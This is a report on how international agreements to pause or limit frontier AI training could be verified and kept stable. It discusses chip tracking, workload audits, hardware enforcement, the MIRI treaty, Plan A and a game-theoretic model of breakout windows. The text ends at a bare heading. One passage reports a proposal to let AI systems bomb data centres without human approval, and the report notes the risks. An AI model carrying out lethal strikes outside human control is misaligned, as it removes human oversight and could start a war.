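The United States and the Soviet Union could verify compliance with SALT I without visiting each other's bases, because they could count missile silos and submarines by satellite. Satellites can also find a large AI data centre, a building that may use a power plant's worth of electricity. But they can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training one that an agreement forbids.

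Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI depends on it. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would need to count these chips and also find out how they had been used over months, much as nuclear inspectors track a reactor's fuel.

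### How to check a limit on training

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses.

Each party declares its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start doing this immediately if they gave each other access. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from it, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only if nobody can extract the secret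 key that identifies the chip, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

Next, the operator of each data centre logs every job its chips run. Inspectors choose some of these jobs and rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. A cluster of 10,000 chips has about 7.3 million chip-hours in a month. If the results match and the logged jobs add up to nearly all of those hours, too little time remains for a forbidden training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every limit short of switching chips off needs this kind of accounting, because a party could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

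Inspectors can also compare the log with physical measurements. Devices on the network cables could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could record the chips' power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested such a check and found that the current chips drew exposed hidden training, but the check could fail without warning if someone had corrupted the reference readings. Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler idea, restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer text questions but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

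If the agreement has rules about the models themselves, inspectors have to test the models and check that the model they test is the one in use. Checking this may be easier than the testing, since the science of testing models is still young.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest step, because inspecting declared sites can never prove that there are no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because models can increasingly be trained across many small sites. Beyond chip tracking, governments would depend on spies, interviews and whistleblowers.

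Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so a party would have to defeat all six to cheat.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their own activity | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough for this use |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data moving between chips | Needs development |
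| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings confirm the declared work | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but hard for other countries to confirm |

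The technical layers are still at the pilot stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on them as a small group. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, one of the firms is building a trial system for re-running jobs on a single rack of chips. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside it would be harder and would probably have to be introduced in phases.

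Accuracy may be as big a problem as cost. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish audited figures on how they divide their compute between research and other uses. They think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. In their example, a company that slows down spends 20 percent of its compute on making models more capable. If the 6 percent is a share of the company's total compute, hidden work could raise that to 26 percent, almost a third more than the company reports.

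A treaty signed today would have to rely on cruder methods than workload verification tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Developing them early is therefore valuable even to governments that doubt they will ever sign a treaty, because it would make signing one in a crisis less disruptive.

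### A treaty that would ban most frontier training

The most detailed proposal for a strict limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would initially make up the council that governs the agreement.

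The treaty would measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. States could freely do runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anything above 10^24 would be illegal. This ceiling is very low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale.

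Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. At that rate, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. The limit on cluster size would therefore make banned training runs impractically slow outside monitored facilities, but some runs that are supposed to be monitored could still be done elsewhere.

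The accounts for a large data centre would have to be very exact. By the same arithmetic, an operator of 10,000 H100s that left just 1 percent of its chip-hours unexplained could do about 1.3 × 10^23 operations a month in those hours and reach the upper threshold in under eight months.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They acknowledge this is controversial but see no alternative, because better methods can replace extra chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, and a single discovery can reduce it by more. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

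Checking the research ban would depend on monitoring people. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to break it, few enough that governments could interview many of them. MIRI adds that some organisations would have auditors on site, whistleblowers could claim asylum, and inspectors could demand to see a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

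Scher and colleagues admit that no government has the political will for such a treaty today. If that changed, inspectors could verify the limits on chips with some confidence, but the ban on research, the part that protects the treaty from a leap, would depend on whether researchers told the truth.

### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its main recommendation, Plan A, is to make all AI research public rather than ban it, so that dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together. The group says it recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen.

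The plan starts with control over chips, as the MIRI treaty does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes three steps:

- The two governments jointly supervise the factories, which may sell AI chips only to licensed buyers.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large sites, and expect to find about 98.5 percent of them.
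- They move these chips to secure, licensed data centres where each side can send auditors and install monitoring equipment.

The necessary equipment would take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. There would be no global regulator, so each country would police its own companies while the others watched. Both governments would raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate, then hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts while AI systems worked on how to make more powerful ones safe.

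Astral Codex Ten assumes that both sides will cheat as much as they can, so the remaining 1.5 percent of chips matters. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with that much compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is plausible because the declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. To match all of them, the secret project would need methods 66 times as efficient. Even two private discoveries, each matching the transformer's 7.2-fold efficiency gain, would make its methods only about 52 times as efficient. But it would need a much smaller gain to match any single company. Openness would also help the secret project, because it could read everyone else's research while keeping its own secret.

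This became the main dispute when the AI Futures Project presented the plan on the forum LessWrong. One critic argued that open research would probably lead to a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system, and wanted severe limits on what researchers may share. Defenders replied that most improvements in methods depend on large amounts of compute, and that Plan A does try to slow them. Another participant asked the critic what would keep a more secretive agreement stable if both governments knew of such a method, since each could then use it secretly. Nobody had a good answer. If such a method exists, neither openness nor secrecy would protect an agreement that depends on counting chips.

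Another objection, from Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and power change. Friedman also rejects calling the AI Futures Project's plan "trustless", since the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors. He is right on both points, though the plan does include a penalty for leaving.

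### Which leaps leave traces

A leap that comes from more chips is relatively easy to see, and one that comes from better ideas may be invisible.

| Source of the leap | What it leaves behind | Best chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| A large undeclared data centre | Construction, electricity use, missing chips | Satellites, sales records, spies |
| A forbidden run in a declared data centre | Unusual power use and traffic, unexplained chip-hours | Sensors, taps, re-running jobs |
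| A forbidden run spread over many small sites | Missing chips, traffic between sites | Chip tracking, whistleblowers |
| A better method on permitted compute | Nothing outside the laboratory | Researchers who talk, tests of new models |

In the hypothetical case of two states with a cap on compute, the discovery belongs in the last row. A simple cap allows it, so a whistleblower would have no violation to report. The MIRI treaty would ban the research itself, which would give the other party a reason to ask questions, and Plan A would require the laboratory to publish.

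A better method also weakens the limit for everyone who has it. This table shows how far the MIRI treaty's upper threshold and its limit on unmonitored clusters would each have to fall to keep capability at its level when the treaty was signed.

| | Operations that 10^24 would now be worth | Threshold needed | Cluster limit needed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| After one year of ordinary progress | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 |
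| After a leap as large as the transformer | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2 |
| After that leap and two ordinary years | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^22 | Less than 1 |

In the table's last row, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. The research ban is meant to prevent this, so the table shows what happens if the ban fails or the parties leave it out. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden discoveries than about steady progress, because when progress is a steady threefold a year, everyone can see the limit weakening and adjust it. MIRI's draft would let a technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days unless the council objected. This provision is sensible, but the body can respond only to a discovery it knows about, and the party that made the discovery would have a seat on the council.

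Tests of new models are therefore the best technical protection against this kind of leap. If a model is much more capable than its declared training should allow, something has changed, regardless of the chip count. A party could avoid the test by not declaring the model, but it would then have to use the model in secret, and running a powerful model at scale also takes many chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring all such use is difficult, and the MIRI treaty mainly covers training.

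### Checks alone, or limits built into chips

All of this assumes that detection is enough. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips that could enforce an agreement as well as provide evidence about it. A second processor in a tamper-resistant case would sit beside each AI chip and oversee it. This processor would only report under what they call a verification-based agreement, but under a ruleset-based agreement it would also block work that breaks the agreed rules.

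The difference is greatest after one side defects. If the chips only report, a party that decides to break the limit openly can start a forbidden training run the same day on chips it already has. The others learn of it quickly, but they must stop it by other means or start their own. Whether the agreement survives depends on how much time they have to respond.

If the chips enforce the limit, the defector first has to defeat the protection on thousands of them or manufacture new chips without it. Either would take time and might be visible, so the other parties would have less reason to rush. But if one side secretly found a way around the limit, the honest side could not use its own chips to catch up, because they would still enforce it.

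Limits built into chips would not stop a leap that came from a better method, because a chip can count operations but not measure how much capability each one produces. The parties would need to agree on lower limits, and the leader would have little reason to consent. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that expire unless the parties renew them, with a basic set of rules as a fallback. If the fallback were strict enough, the leader would lose something by refusing a new deal. Aarne and Petrie also discuss extending the old rules when the parties disagree, which would protect a country from blackmail but reduce the pressure on the leader to agree.

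Aarne and Petrie conclude from a simple model that agreements of this sort could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though the model gives each state only two choices. Much depends on whether the devices could be trusted. They propose testing one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If *n* devices were compromised, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is less than 10 percent for 100 devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. This would probably catch a state preparing a huge secret training run, but it would often miss one that wanted to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre, since a single compromised device might be enough for that.

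Plan A adds a cruder form of enforcement, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips that the other had added since signing, either with kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, suggests that the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Destroying the chips would take away much of what a defector could gain from those it had declared. But a rival could also use a kill switch as a weapon, and a government might not want its economy to depend on chips that a rival could destroy. A leap would also make the threat less equal, because a state with a much better method would lose less from the destruction of its chips.

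### Transparency and military secrets

Rivals might reject good inspections because they reveal too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to make a state's weapons visible enough to prove compliance, but not so visible that an enemy learns how to defeat them. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the two states arm even though each would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the rivalries of the 1920s and 1930s, in the Cold War and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to let inspectors confirm that it had disarmed, but the same inspections could help its enemies plan an attack.

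The negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over a similar fear. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the two sides disagreed only on the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would be spies, offered three. Later that year they banned all tests except those underground, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes and would have required inspectors.

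AI makes the conflict between inspection and security worse in some ways. A list of data centres that helps inspectors would also help anyone planning the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The same chips may serve a bank and an air force on the same day. An inspector who learns how a laboratory trains its models may gain information more valuable than the location of a missile.

Much of the technical work on verification is meant to avoid this choice. Trusted hardware could run an approved test on a model and reveal only the result. Inspectors could re-run jobs in a data centre that no data can leave, and a chip could prove roughly where it is without showing what it is doing. To address fears of hidden flaws in the equipment, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build its own version of the monitoring processor and that the device shut down if the two give different results.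 Plan A instead proposes publishing the research, which would leave less to steal.

These proposals would probably help most with commercial secrets. Military secrets are harder, because exempting military data centres would leave an obvious place for a breakout, while including them would require each army to admit its rival's equipment. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate, but they also discuss its limits. A capability leap would sharpen the conflict between secrecy and inspection, because the leader would have a more valuable secret to protect just as the follower became more anxious to look.

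### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States can also sign a treaty that doesn't provide for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government had already decided to cheat. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines, and used it to greatly expand its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but vaccine and weapons laboratories look much alike from above.

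The clearest outward sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced suspicions the following year, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable, and the question remained open for over a decade. In the 1990s a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the same day.

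Other governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. His account led to British and American visits to several sites in 1991, where Soviet hosts still denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

The Soviet Union secretly breached the Biological Weapons Convention from the first day, but no party left before this was revealed, and the convention is still in force. It did restrain others. It probably survived the revelation because the United States had given up biological weapons for its own reasons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it did not need to match the Soviet programme. A government that discovered a secret AI programme might feel that it had to match it at once.

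The Biopreparat case also shows the risk of relying on insiders. Of the six layers, the three that depend on people are the ones governments could use now, and they would be the main protection against a leap in methods. Biopreparat employed far more people than a new training method would need, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior insider told the West. AI researchers change jobs and talk more freely than Soviet weapons scientists did, at least in the United States. They might not be as free to do so in a Chinese military laboratory, or in an American one under wartime secrecy.

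## How much warning an agreement needs

The Biological Weapons Convention survived about fifteen years of undetected Soviet cheating. An AI agreement would have much less time. Its survival depends on the response window, the time a party has to detect and answer a breakout before losing its position. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long this window must be for two rivals to keep a pause on frontier AI, and how the window changes during the pause. Gan chose most of the numbers for illustration, but they help show what an agreement depends on and how large a leap it could survive.

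### Four outcomes

In Gan's model, two countries, a leader and a follower, have agreed to pause research that makes AI more capable, and each must decide whether to comply or secretly advance. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of the control, so its total stake is 3. Gan multiplies the stake by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90 percent if neither country advances, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2.

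| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C): both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout (T): it advances and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (R): both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S): it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Cooperation is worth the difference, 1.5, to each country.

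### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it may cost

Suppose inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance that they find nothing during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). If they find the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in a race. Breaking out is therefore not worthwhile if

(T − R) × e^(−*mw*) ≤ C − R

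which means that the monitoring rate must be at least

*m* = ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / *w* = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Halving the window doubles the monitoring that the parties need. But monitoring costs each country 27 × *m* in Gan's example, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The most they will pay for is

*m* = (C − R) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

or one finding every 18 months on average. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

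With a window of 12 months, inspections need to produce only 0.0319 findings per month, which gives a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a party that cheats loses 1.5 compared with complying if it is caught in time, and gains only 0.7 if it is not.

Even the most intensive monitoring that both countries would pay for has only a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months, and governments would probably want better odds. By the same formula, a 90 percent chance would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. An agreement like this therefore protects its parties against a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but not against one that is overconfident or cares more about winning. Inspectors may also be unable to achieve a given detection rate no matter how much is spent, since a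 state that actively conceals its sites could hide the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

### Why the window shrinks

Gan's follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. As the gap closes, there is less left to pick up, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that had been keeping pace entirely through its own research would close a six-month gap in about six months.

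The six-month and 12-month figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year. Both estimates are judgements, although the first is consistent with the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured.

During the pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, so the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts from the same level of capability but advances faster.

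| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then the agreement is supportable, meaning both countries could rationally accept and keep it. By month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

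In Powell's account of why bargains fail, the balance of power shifts during the bargain. Here no shift would be visible, because tests of both countries' models would give the same results at month 18 as on the first day. Negotiators could therefore easily overlook that inspectors have less time to find a breakout as the agreement goes on, and set a fixed standard for inspections. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is just enough at the start. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower has already been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

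### What lengthens or shortens an agreement's life

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on Gan's inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting after an alarm takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting after an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
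| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The figure for cheaper monitoring is at the limit of what the model covers. The pause in Gan's model is due to end after 36 months, so a follower that broke out after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

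The monitoring cost in this example covers only resources. If inspections also reveal military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman fear, the true figure is higher, and doubling it would be enough to stop the agreement from starting. Technical work on verification could therefore determine whether two states sign at all, as well as help catch cheats.

The agreement could also commit the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, with inspectors checking this too. Gan's simulation of a three-year pause suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third. In the example, the risk falls from 10 percent to 6.8 percent and the payoff of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. The follower could still catch up just as fast, but breaking out would be less tempting, and monitoring would be worth slightly more. The parties would then need a window of only 5.44 months,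 which gives them more than six extra months. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

The leader can also guard its discoveries better. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. A drawback of Plan A is that it would publish all AI research, which would give a follower more to copy.

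Near-equal rivals have the least time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between them possible, because it would then need only 3.45 months of warning. If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever breaks out is ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a decisive lead has to be large. If a decisive lead equals 12 months of progress at the initial pace, the agreement is supportable until month 12.4, but if six months of progress is enough, it is never supportable.

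The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on the measure. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. Epoch AI's figure of seven months suggests a larger gap, though it also found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. Gan calculates that for an agreement to start, a follower that copies nothing must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. By the same formula, a seven-month lag would be enough only if China had less than about 46 percent of America's compute. American chip restrictions, which China resents, therefore make a pause easier to sustain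 in this one respect.

### A leap by the follower

Gan assumes that research speed grows smoothly and does not model a leap. The figures in the next table are this report's own calculations from Gan's formulas, assuming that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stay fixed. A leap that speeds up the follower's own research shortens the response window, and the agreement is no longer supportable once the window falls below 6.89 months.

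| Months into the pause | Window before the leap, in months | Share of the window the leap must remove | Increase in the follower's own research speed that does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 43% | 3.0 times |
| 6 | 10.25 | 33% | 2.1 times |
| 12 | 8.61 | 20% | 1.5 times |
| 18 | 7.10 | 3% | 1.05 times |

Since research speed already doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it again has the same effect as 12 more months of compute growth. If the follower made such a discovery on the first day, the agreement would be supportable until about month 7 instead of month 19. If it made the same discovery after month 7, the agreement would stop being supportable immediately. In this model, almost any leap by the follower could end an agreement that has lasted a year and a half, even though such an agreement may look well established.

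The table also assumes that both countries learn of the leap and pay for more monitoring in time. If the follower hides the leap, monitoring stays at its old level. If the countries had paid for only the minimum monitoring, they would have no margin, because breaking out is exactly as good as complying at that level, so any shortening of the window makes breaking out better.

The parties could build in a safety margin by paying from the start for the monitoring they would otherwise need at month 12. This would cost each of them 1.20 instead of 0.86, and monitoring would still deter a follower that had secretly doubled its research speed in the first weeks. The price seems reasonable, but the margin would shrink every month as compute grew, and a government that had seen no sign of cheating might be tempted to save the money.

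### A leap by the leader

A leap by the leader changes what each side expects from a race. Gan's example gives each country half the control. If the leader could expect 60 percent, the follower's payoff from a race would fall from 1.0 to 0.76. Its payoff from cooperation would also fall, from 2.5 to 2.14, because the pause preserves the existing balance. The follower's payoff from a successful breakout would still be 3.2.

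| Leader's expected share of control in a race | Window needed, in months | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 11.15 | 2.9 |

The follower becomes more tempted to break out because complying is worth less to it. It will also pay less for monitoring when the parties need more of it. By the same formulas, the agreement could not start if the leader expected more than about 62 percent.

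The leader becomes less tempted to break out, because with a 60 percent share it would gain only 0.34 from success, compared with 0.7 before. A better method would also let it break out faster, leaving the follower less time to respond. If the leader's breakout would previously have taken 12 months to become decisive, doubling its research speed on the first day would cut this to about seven months. But because the leader is less tempted, less than four months would be enough to deter it. On these numbers, the follower is more likely to cheat, even when the leader made the discovery.

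A leap by the leader could help stabilise the agreement in ways that Gan's payoffs leave out. If the leader moved further ahead before the pause, the follower would need longer to catch up, and Gan notes that this would work against the effect of the unequal shares. A new method that the leader discovered during the pause but did not use would not widen the gap, but a follower might still doubt the value of overtaking a rival that could quickly retake the lead. If so, a breakout would be worth less than 3.2 and the agreement would last longer than the table suggests.

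### Whether a country would really restart

Detection deters a breakout only if the country that discovers it would respond. In Gan's example it would, because the payoff is 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control but costs more and adds to the danger.

If a race is dangerous enough, waiting is better than racing, and a threat to resume racing is not credible. With the other inputs fixed, this happens once the risk of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 percent. The follower's threat also loses credibility if its expected share of control falls to a third or less, because it then has too little to gain from racing. A very large leap by the leader might have this effect.

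Gan also tries the much higher risks that the AI Futures Project considers plausible, under which a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk the leader would not restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. The agreement is then supportable only until month 10.4. The parties would have to get through the first six months without deterrence.

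A lower risk does not solve the problem, because it also makes a pause less valuable. If a race carries a 28 percent risk, each country would restart without hesitation, but the agreement can be sustained for only a few days, or about five months if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement therefore lasts longest when governments think a race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would refuse to join one. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may disagree on where that range lies, and a leap could suddenly change their views.

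Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Plan A's harsher response, destroying the other side's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents an attack, but here it would discourage the attack meant to enforce the deal. A state that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own, at enormous cost to its economy. The paper warns that a new president might hesitate for a few days, which could be too long, and suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also contradict the understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, and a false alarm could start a war.

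Even a successful response to a breakout would not restore the pause. In Gan's model, that response is a race. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the parties could not easily go back, because the owner of a dangerous model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. So the agreement survives only if the threat of a response deters a breakout.

### Invented payoffs and growing compute

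Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. If full control were worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas would give a required window of 8.6 months, and the agreement would be supportable for about a year. If control were worth 3, that period would be about two and a half years. Official talk of AI as the key to world power suggests the higher value.

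Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the full simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day does overtake the waiting leader, but its research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the aim is to build that AI first, the follower's breakout fails. The shrinking window is important only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack.

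In the model, each country makes one secret, irreversible choice, and every finding is accurate. Real governments would deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier, but they would also face false alarms and rivals that conceal what they know. A third country could also catch up. Even with only two countries and perfect information, both could still race, because neither will pause if it expects the other to race.

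For these reasons, month 18.9 is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project did forecast the outcome of its own plan. Friedman reports that it gave the deal a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6 percent a year, close to the 5 percent in the worked example for military alliances. Gan's results suggest that the risk would rise, because the same leap does more damage each year that compute grows.

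Forethought reaches the same conclusion about compute through a different argument. It expects total compute under Plan A to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal broke down, a burst of AI self-improvement that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so inspectors would have only days to find a breakout.

Much of the difference from Gan's figures comes from how strongly compute affects research. In *Plan A*, its follow-up to the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow such a burst about sixfold, while Gan's square root implies only a threefold slowdown. At the higher figure, Gan's window would shrink about 1.5 times as fast. However, compute in *Plan A* grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. At that pace, an agreement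 that would have lasted 19 months might last nearly five years, about as long as *Plan A*'s pause. But that pause would begin with far more compute than exists today and with China close to the frontier, so the window could be short from the start.

The parties could avoid most of this by limiting the growth of compute itself. Forethought leans towards starting with such a limit, partly because a government can add chips later more easily than it can destroy them. The AI Futures Project lists a similar variant as worth studying, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict both compute and research. If compute stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

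Better methods could still shorten the warning time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and considers such progress almost impossible to reverse.

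## Payments that could keep parties inside

In Gan's example, a pause on AI fails once it is worth less to a party than a race. More inspections would not help at that point, because they reduce what the pause is worth to each party. A side payment could help by making the pause worth more. It can be money, technology, access or a concession on another issue, given to a party for joining an agreement or staying in it.

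### Who pays whom

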